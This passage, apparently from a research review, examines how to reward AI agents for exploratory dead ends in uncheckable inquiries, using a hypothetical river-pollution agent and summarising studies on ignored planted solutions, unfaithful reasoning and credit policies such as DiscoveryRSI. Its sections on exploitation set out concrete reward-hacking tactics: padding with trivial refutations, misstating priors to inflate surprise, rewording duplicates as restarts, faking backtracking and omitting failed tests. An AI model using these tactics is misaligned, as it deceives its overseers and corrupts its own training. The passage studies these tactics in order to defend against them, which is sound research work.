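Repeating a test can be worthwhile. With the imperfect assay, a second, independent clean result would reduce the probability of runoff from about 17% to about 4%. Recording only "runoff ruled out" would discourage a useful check. The record also needs to include how many samples the agent took, where it took them and how often the assay fails.

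A good record is useful only if someone acts on it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents act on what they find by planting complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench (software repairs), the solution was in a file called "solution" in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld (managing simulated emails and calendars), the help text described a command that would return the solution. The researchers gave each agent ten attempts at every task and recorded how often it came across the file or command and how often it then opened or ran it.

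| Benchmark | Attempts in which the agent saw the solution | Attempts in which it used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | Over 90% | Under 7% |

The ranges cover three models. In the most extreme case, GPT-oss 120B saw the description of the AppWorld command in 97.5% of attempts and called it in 0.5%. Planting the solutions raised that model's success rate by 11.4 points on Terminal-Bench, but by only 2.6 on AppWorld and 1.0 on SWE-Bench.

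Agents may also have ignored the solutions because they had learned not to cheat, in which case avoiding a file called "solution" would be good behaviour. Engländer and colleagues tried other names and formats to check that the result didn't depend on one of them, but any complete solution might look suspicious. At least part of the problem seems to have been inattention, since GPT-oss 120B used 18% of the solutions it saw on Terminal-Bench when it reasoned briefly and 46% when it reasoned at length.

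The agents' tools and training also affected how often they used the solutions they saw. When the researchers added a special tool for editing files, agents solved more SWE-Bench tasks but used fewer of those solutions. A model trained on AppWorld tasks solved 44.2% of tasks there on a single attempt, compared with 34.5% for a model trained on a broader set. But it used the planted solution less often, and across ten attempts it solved fewer of the tasks at least once (65.8% compared with 69.0%). Narrow training seems to have made its attempts more alike.

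These were finished solutions, not reports of failure, and the tasks had checkable answers. A note such as "ten clean samples downstream of the farms" would look less like cheating but would also be easier to overlook. Engländer and colleagues reasonably expect agents that ignore an obvious solution to miss subtler information too. A developer could reduce the problem by putting the relevant findings in the agent's prompt, as EpiCompass does with its summaries, instead of leaving them in a file. The agent would still have to use them, and the scientific agents that Ríos-García and colleagues studied often ignored even evidence they had gathered themselves.

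### Rewarding the search or the record

None of these experiments rewarded an agent for a dead end, so they are only indirect evidence for how to assign credit. Rewarding the amount of exploration has the least support, because attempts with more abandoned steps were more often wrong, even on the same problem, and models in the training studies needed examples of good search habits but no reward for each failed branch. Penalizing every dead end has hardly more support, since models that never leave their first hypothesis also do badly.

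Where a program can check the answer, extra credit may be unnecessary. Once Llama had been shown examples of backtracking, it learned to backtrack more under a reward for right answers alone. In the river case no such reward is available, so a developer who wants the agent to keep testing hypotheses has to encourage it another way.

Rewarding an accurate record of the result looks more promising. In three of the four editing comparisons, a short summary kept at least 80% of the benefit of removing the dead end. In an empirical inquiry, it would also preserve the evidence. Other investigators need the same summary, with enough detail about the method to decide whether to repeat the test. The exception, GPT-oss at its first failed branch, is a reason to test summaries on each model before relying on them.

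The agent that receives the record may also need a reward for using it. If it reads that runoff has been tested and orders the same assay again without a reason, the first agent's work is wasted, no matter how large a reward that agent got for writing it down.

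## How credit for exploration can be exploited and limited

Any reward for an accurate record of exploration depends on a document the agent writes itself. The grader can read what the agent proposed, tested and dropped, but cannot tell how hard it tried or whether it took the dropped hypotheses seriously. *Reward hacking* means raising a reward in ways its designers did not intend. Credit for dead ends would add a component to the reward, and the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each added component gives the model something new to exploit.

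### Credit without exploration

If a grader gives a fixed amount of credit for every hypothesis that the river agent competently refutes, the agent could blame the fish's disappearance on the green bridge, then on a new bus timetable, then on the election of a mayor, and refute each in turn. All its inferences would be valid and its results true. Basing credit on expected information would reduce the reward to almost nothing, but only if the grader used a realistic probability for each hypothesis. If the agent claims a 50% chance that the green bridge is to blame, a perfect test of that hypothesis appears to be expected to yield a full bit of information.

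Models already pad their work when a reward allows it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a model to write critiques that resemble human ones. When the reward measured only how much of the human critique the model covered, the model wrote too many critiques, and its benchmark results got worse even as its training reward rose. An agent that listed every conceivable cause of the fish decline would be padding its work in much the same way.

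A model can also earn credit by repeating a test under a new name. AutoDiscovery rewarded some derivative findings, even though there was no sign that the model was repeating itself on purpose.

In the critique experiment, the researchers changed the reward to one that also penalized superfluous points. Late in training, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its responses became very long. Its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then told the model that compared the critiques to check for repeated arguments first. *Chart-RVR* (2025), a paper on training models to read charts, reports that models produced identical, redundant steps when rewarded for longer reasoning.

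Averaging step rewards instead of adding them up removes the direct benefit of length, and *rePIRL* (2026) uses an average for this reason. But an agent can still raise an average by adding easy steps. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, tried a reward that a PRM computes from its own judgements:

reward = 0.4 × (steps judged correct / all steps) + 0.6 × (1 if the PRM accepts the solution, otherwise 0)

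If three of six steps are correct, adding six trivial correct steps raises the correct share from 0.50 to 0.75 and the reward by 0.10. An agent could also merge its whole argument into one step, which would get a perfect share if the PRM marked it correct. Rahman and colleagues found that models exploited rewards of this general type. Their reward is zero for solutions with more than one answer or with text after the answer.

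The agent can also misstate its beliefs to make a result look surprising. Suppose the reward is the divergence of posterior from prior, and the evidence supports a 0.5 probability of runoff. An honest agent earns 1.00 bit from a perfect sediment test. An agent that claims 0.9 earns 1.74 bits on average, because the large reward when runoff is refuted more than makes up for the small reward when it is confirmed.

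A *logarithmic scoring rule*, the usual remedy for dishonest forecasts, doesn't work here. It penalizes forecasters by −log₂ of the probability they gave to what happened, so they do best by reporting honestly. With a perfect test, that penalty would equal the divergence and cancel the reward for surprise. The grader therefore has to estimate the prior itself or get it from a separate model whose reward doesn't depend on the answer. AutoDiscovery uses a fixed model, which avoids this problem only as long as nobody trains that model on the reward.

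The agent could also exploit noise by comparing the fish counts with twenty irrelevant quantities, such as the phase of the moon, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. It would have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent effect, which should be surprising under any sensible model. It could earn credit for finding the effect and again for refuting it with new data. None of this is expected to help explain the decline, but to see that, the grader has to recognise that the quantities are irrelevant.

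Finally, the agent can fake its backtracking. Suppose it has decided from the start that a parasite is the explanation, because one killed the fish in a neighbouring river. It writes a page about runoff, then claims to have reconsidered and turns to the parasite. Potential-based shaping gives no net reward for leaving a position and returning to it if the state records only the agent's position in the search, but this also denies reward to an agent that backtracks sincerely.

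### Reflection that does not affect the answer

Some reasoning that looks exploratory has little effect on a model's answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems, with 3,427 attempts by each model. They counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection. More than 90% of reflections confirmed the model's existing answer, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflection used 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easier problems.

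A check that only confirms an answer may still be useful as training data. Kang and colleagues trained two models on solutions cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the number of training tokens the same in each set. The models trained on six candidates were about 4 points more accurate than those trained on one. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, not better corrections.

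In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the influence of individual reasoning steps. They slightly changed the numbers in a step and recorded how much the model's confidence in its original final answer changed, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps also altered. The step's score was the average size of the two effects. On one maths benchmark, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, scored 0.005 or less. For Qwen3.6-35B, the figure was nearly 60%.

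Zhao and colleagues call these steps "decorative". Most were ordinary calculations, but in some the model appeared to check its work. The label suggests more pretence than the experiment can show, because a model may write down a correct calculation that it doesn't need. The method is also hard to apply to a step such as "runoff may be the cause", which contains no number to change.

Backtracking seems more likely than reflection in general to accompany a real change in a model's belief. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. On questions that mostly required recall, they could often predict the answer long before it was evident from the written reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning kept pace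 with its internal state. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses that also contained large internal changes of belief, but the evidence was inconsistent on whether they occurred at the same point as those changes.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) also found little sign of empty reasoning. In nearly all the models it tested, the probability of the final answer rose as the model read more of its own reasoning.

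None of these studies rewarded a model for backtracking. If training rewarded phrases like "let me reconsider" on their own, backtracking might no longer indicate a real change of belief, because a model can write the phrase far more easily than it can find something to reconsider.

### Step rewards with and without an outcome reward

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compared several mixtures of process and outcome rewards for training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on grade-school maths. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

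They measured accuracy on 1,319 test questions and examined the reasoning for 45 of them. *Trace validity* is the share of solutions whose reasoning was well formed, without contradictions or unsupported jumps. *Extra length* is the average deviation from the number of steps in the reference solution.

| Reward | Accuracy | Trace validity | Extra length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 33.1% | 0.56 | 3.00 |
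| Outcome only | 53.8% | 0.40 | 3.64 |
| Process only | 63.7% | 0.22 | 6.49 |
| Nine-tenths process, one-tenth outcome | 61.1% | 0.60 | 3.49 |

After training with the process reward alone, the model wrote valid reasoning for about 10 of the 45 questions, down from 25 before training. Adding a tenth of outcome reward raised this to 27. The process-only model sometimes repeated steps or digressed before returning to the right calculation, and its solutions were the longest despite the length penalty.

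However, the process-only model was also the most accurate, so its training didn't simply fail. On the 45 questions, only 64% of its steps matched the reference, compared with 79% for the untrained model, so it hadn't become good at satisfying its own reward either. Palandye and colleagues claim in their abstract that this model produced more valid steps and less excess length, but their measurements contradict this. They trained each model only once, and 45 questions is a small sample. More outcome reward wasn't always better, since a mixture with nine-tenths outcome reward was only 49.3% accurate, lower than outcome reward alone.

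Zhang and colleagues found some evidence of the same pattern. When they trained models with two other kinds of step reward, the reward rose quickly while the output became repetitive and accuracy fell. Their own method, which ties step rewards to the final outcome, avoided this. A small reward for being right may prevent much of the abuse of step rewards, but nobody can give that reward to the river agent.

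When there is no answer key, a judge's overall verdict might take its place. Rahman and colleagues trained a process reward model (PRM) without answer keys and rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model only for the PRM's final verdict on each solution. The model averaged 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a model rewarded for matching the known answers. This is encouraging for maths, where a judge can check a solution by reading it, but a judge reading a report on a river study couldn't tell from the text that the laboratory had mixed up its samples.

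### Tolerating failure and rewarding later success

Economists have studied how to pay people to explore when the employer can't see exactly what they do. In *Motivating Innovation* (2011), Gustavo Manso modelled an agent who works for two periods and can shirk, use a familiar method, or try a new one that is probably worse but might be much better. The best contract for encouraging the agent to try the new method tolerates early failure, or in some cases rewards it, and also rewards later success.

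A hypothetical example shows why the timing matters. Suppose the familiar method succeeds 50% of the time. The new method has a 40% chance of being good, and it succeeds 90% of the time if it is good and 10% of the time if it isn't. An agent that tries the new method first has a 42% chance of success in the first period. It then keeps the new method if it worked and returns to the familiar one if it didn't, which gives it a 62% chance of success in the second period. A shirker succeeds 10% of the time.

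| What earns one unit of pay | New method first | Familiar method | Shirking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in period 1 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Success in period 2 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Failure in period 1 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Paying for early success encourages agents to use the familiar method, and paying for early failure encourages them to shirk. Only paying for later success encourages them to explore. Tolerating failure is safe in this example because the later payment distinguishes agents who learned something from those who did nothing.

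Florian Ederer and Manso tested the idea in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013). Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds and chose its location, recipe and price. They started with a description of a strategy that worked reasonably well, but a different location was more profitable. One group received a fixed wage, another a share of the profits from all 20 rounds, and a third a share from only the last ten. The third group explored more and was the most likely to find the better strategy. In further treatments, the threat of early dismissal reduced exploration, and a payment on dismissal partly offset this.

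In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Manso looked for the same effect among scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) funds researchers for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives grants for defined projects, with shorter review cycles. HHMI researchers produced far more highly cited papers than similarly accomplished NIH-funded researchers, and moved more into new topics. They also published more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work, as one would expect from people taking more risks. The comparison relied on statistical matching rather than random assignment, so differences in the researchers or in the amount of money could explain part of the result.

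The most important condition in all three studies is a later success that somebody can observe and reward, and an uncheckable inquiry lacks it. Lemonade sales appear at the end of every round, and citations accumulate within a few years. If the river authority has to assign rewards this week, it can tolerate a failed test but can't make the rest of the agent's reward depend on finding the true cause. A grader who tolerates failure without rewarding later success is in the last row of the table, where a shirker does best.

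Manso found that commitment to a long-term plan and timely feedback also help motivate exploration, but these conditions may not hold for the agent. A developer may replace the model before the authority learns whether the agent's conclusions are right, and the agent gets no feedback on them in the meantime. The economic studies therefore support tolerating dead ends, but not rewarding them on the agent's word.

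### How DiscoveryRSI assigns credit

*DiscoveryRSI* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a credit policy for research whose results nobody has yet checked. Several language-model agents propose and revise hypotheses, mostly in the life sciences, and the researchers then train a new model on the records. Each hypothesis must include a claim, a plan for investigating it, criteria for interpreting the result, and alternative explanations. A negative result can count as valuable if it changes what researchers understand or should do next.

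A critic model compares pairs of hypotheses without knowing which agents produced them. A rating system designed for competitive games turns these preferences into a ranking, and the policy gives each valid hypothesis a weight:

weight = min(2, 0.5 + 1.5 × rank × coverage × certainty + 0.25 × progress)

Rank, coverage and certainty all lie between 0 and 1. Coverage rises with the number of comparisons, and certainty rises as the rating becomes more precise. Progress is 1 if another judge model finds that a revision made substantive progress or repaired an important flaw. A hypothesis with 0.5 each for rank, coverage and certainty and no recorded progress gets a weight of 0.69. A revision that only repeats earlier work gets nothing.

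The policy then divides the weight among the agents with a documented contribution. The agent that coordinated the work gets 20%, and the agents that produced or supported the hypothesis share the other 80%. An agent gets no share just for taking part in the same session, and the policy leaves a share unassigned if the records don't show who earned it.

Exact duplicates earn no extra credit, and a family of related hypotheses can earn at most 2 units in total. If the river agent wrote ten versions of the runoff hypothesis, each with a weight of 0.69, the cap would reduce each weight to 0.2. A single agent record is also limited to 2 units. These caps apply before a final adjustment that balances research fields, so they don't determine a family's exact influence on training.

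The cap depends on recognising that hypotheses are related. DiscoveryRSI does this with recorded ancestry and exact matches, but Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that reworded duplicates remain a problem. An agent can also "restart", which opens a new question with no recorded parent. If the river agent presented "pesticide from the northern farms" as a restart, it would probably receive a fresh allowance.

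Credit determines how strongly the new model learns to imitate an agent's actions. Known failed actions and the results of tool calls stay in the training text as context, but the model isn't trained to reproduce them. Only 2.1% of the training tokens were direct targets. In the river case, the record might show the agent sampling upstream, noticing the mistake and sampling again downstream. The model would learn to write the correction with the mistake in its context. The policy never penalises a dead end, because withholding credit from an action only means that the model doesn't imitate it.

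After two rounds of improvement, the average quality score for hypotheses rose from 4.86 to 5.39 out of 10. Falsifiability rose from 4.00 to 6.20 and consideration of alternative explanations from 4.44 to 5.98, but importance fell from 6.48 to 6.04 and novelty from 4.87 to 4.58. The share of episodes in which the agents restarted also fell, from 21.7% to 5.0%. The system learned to develop its existing ideas more carefully, but it opened new directions less often. This is worrying for a policy meant to support exploration, although the base model may have been restarting too often.

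Language models compared the hypotheses during training and also produced these quality scores, so the new model may have learned partly to write hypotheses that language models rate highly. Zhong and colleagues also asked 27 people with biomedical or clinical research backgrounds to rate 292 proposals. These reviewers judged that 41% of DiscoveryRSI's revisions improved the hypothesis and 12% made it worse, compared with 31% and 32% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average gain was only 0.07 points on a four-point scale. The reviewers rated the new model's hypotheses above those of GPT-6 Luna for importance, but below them for alternative explanations and informative results.

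Another comparison measured how often the hypotheses were connected to papers published after each model's cutoff date. The rate was 6.3% for DiscoveryRSI, 2.5% for GPT models and 2.3% for Claude Opus 5. A language model made these judgements too, and the search used only the first 6,000 characters of each proposal, which put Claude's much longer proposals at a disadvantage. Among the proposals that passed the initial search, the rates for DiscoveryRSI and Claude were almost the same.

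The study also didn't test the credit rules separately from the other changes to the system. It produced plans for investigations but didn't run the experiments that could have refuted the hypotheses. It shows that a developer can operate such a policy at a reasonable scale, but not whether the policy rewards the right dead ends.

### Criteria fixed before the test

*Registered reports* are a human precedent for the decision criteria in DiscoveryRSI. A journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect data. If the plan is good enough, the journal commits to publishing the article whatever the result, provided the researchers follow the plan. They can still report unplanned analyses if they label them as such.

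Hypotheses fail much more often in registered reports than in ordinary articles. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared the two formats in psychology and found that the first hypothesis was supported in 96% of ordinary articles and 44% of registered reports. Part of this large gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for claims they already doubt.

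The river agent could likewise receive credit for its plan before the sediment samples reach the laboratory. The grader would judge whether runoff was worth testing and whether the proposed test could produce evidence against it. The agent then couldn't claim afterwards that a clean sample was a great surprise, and the grader would reject the green bridge idea as not worth testing. This works only if the agent hasn't already seen the data. An agent analysing an existing table could look at the answer, write a plan to match, and then run the test, unless the developer logs its access.

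Crediting only plans would discourage research that begins without a clear question. An agent that examines the riverbed because something looks odd can't say in advance what would count as a success, so it would learn to avoid such work. A developer could reserve some of the budget for unplanned exploration and credit a discovery only when it leads to a test with fixed criteria. The agent that noticed the unexpected industrial chemical would then get its reward only after its discovery led to such a test.

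### One payment for each result

A grader can avoid crediting the same finding twice by keeping its own probabilities for the possible causes, updating them after each test, and using them to value the next one. The river agent starts with 1.485 bits of uncertainty about the cause, so if the grader's probabilities are sound, the expected gains from all the tests in a fixed plan can't total more than 1.485 bits. Once a perfect test has refuted runoff, refuting it again earns no more credit, even under a different name.

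This is better than refusing credit for duplicates, which would discourage useful replication. With the assay that misses residues 20% of the time, the first test has an expected gain of 0.61 bits. After a clean result, a second independent test still has an expected gain of 0.45 bits. The expected gain from the second test is smaller if both tests could fail for the same reason, such as a faulty batch of chemicals, so the agent should explain why it expects the errors to be independent.

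The running probabilities require someone to decide how much one finding implies about another. Agarwal and colleagues asked experts to do this for 50 hypotheses in each of two fields, showing them the five most similar earlier findings for each hypothesis. The experts changed their beliefs about half the time. If a grader overestimates how closely findings are related, it will deny credit for a real discovery. For example, it might treat a clean stretch of river as proof that the next stretch is clean, even though a different farm drains into that next stretch.

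### A charge for cost

Charging for the resources that each test uses makes padding unprofitable. A simple rule is

credit = expected gain in bits − price × cost

Suppose the sediment test uses 10 units of resources and a perfect recount of the fish uses 2, as in the earlier example, and each unit reduces the credit by 0.05 bits. The sediment test earns 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50 bits, and the recount earns 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62. If testing the green bridge also uses 2 units, it loses 0.09. The agent now has a reason to start with the recount and skip the bridge test.

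The result depends heavily on the size of the penalty. At 0.12 bits per unit, the sediment test would lose 0.20, and the agent would never investigate the leading hypothesis. Any penalty for written reasoning also hurts an honest agent more than a dishonest one if the honest agent needs the space to think. When Kang and colleagues stopped their models' reflections early, token use fell by 24.5%, but accuracy also fell by up to 2.9 points.

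A penalty for length should vary with the difficulty of the question. Boppana and colleagues stopped models once their internal activations indicated a confident answer. This saved up to 80% of the tokens on recall questions but only 30% on harder science questions, with similar accuracy on both. A fixed limit would have been too generous for one set or too strict for the other. Penalizing tests and samples is easier to justify than penalizing words, because it doesn't discourage the agent from thinking carefully.

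The agent might also learn to avoid the charge by leaving failed tests out of its record, so the developer should take the costs from laboratory bills and software logs, not from the agent's report. The developer should also let the agent summarise a failed branch briefly, because in most of the maths experiments short summaries kept most of the benefit of removing the branch.

### Audits of a sample

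A grader that can't examine every record closely can examine a few. Suppose a faked dead end earns 1 unit of credit, the developer audits 5% of records, and an audit detects 80% of fakes. Each fake then has a 4% chance of being caught. For faking to lose the agent credit on average, the penalty must exceed 24 units, on top of the loss of the 1 unit earned.

A penalty that large also harms honest agents. If auditors wrongly condemn 2% of the honest records they examine, honest agents lose about 2.5% of their expected credit. If the error rate is 20% for records that contain unusual hypotheses, honest agents lose a quarter of their expected credit for such work, which gives them a strong reason to stay with conventional ideas. Rare, heavy penalties also make training less stable. Auditing more records would allow a smaller penalty, but skilled reviewers have limited time.

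Auditors should check what the agent's text alone can't establish. In the river case, they would read the original laboratory report, confirm where the samples came from, and sometimes repeat the assay. This would catch the agent that misread 80 micrograms as 0.08. They could also restart the agent from a point before the supposed dead end and see whether it reached the same conclusion. The experiments on decorative steps and internal beliefs suggest further checks, but these require access to the model and can't prove insincerity. An agent may doubt a hypothesis and still test it honestly because the river authority needs to see it ruled out.

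Hiding the final answer from the auditors at first may help. Rahman and colleagues found that PRMs trained on judgements made with an answer key were slightly worse at finding errors than those trained on majority votes made without one, scoring 66.4 compared with 67.5. They attribute this to judges that accepted flawed steps when the final answer was right and rejected sound steps when it was wrong, which resembles the outcome bias Baron and Hershey found in people. In a separate check, the majority of 16 judgements matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single judgement.

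More votes don't help if all the judges share a mistake. If every judge model has learned the false claim that pesticide always stays in river mud for months, sixteen of them will accept the same faulty refutation. Some auditors should therefore be human experts in the subject, and the developer should occasionally give them planted cases in which it already knows that a dead end is fake or that an odd-looking hypothesis was reasonable. The developer can then measure how often the auditors miss cheating and how often they punish honest exploration, and it needs both rates to set the penalty.
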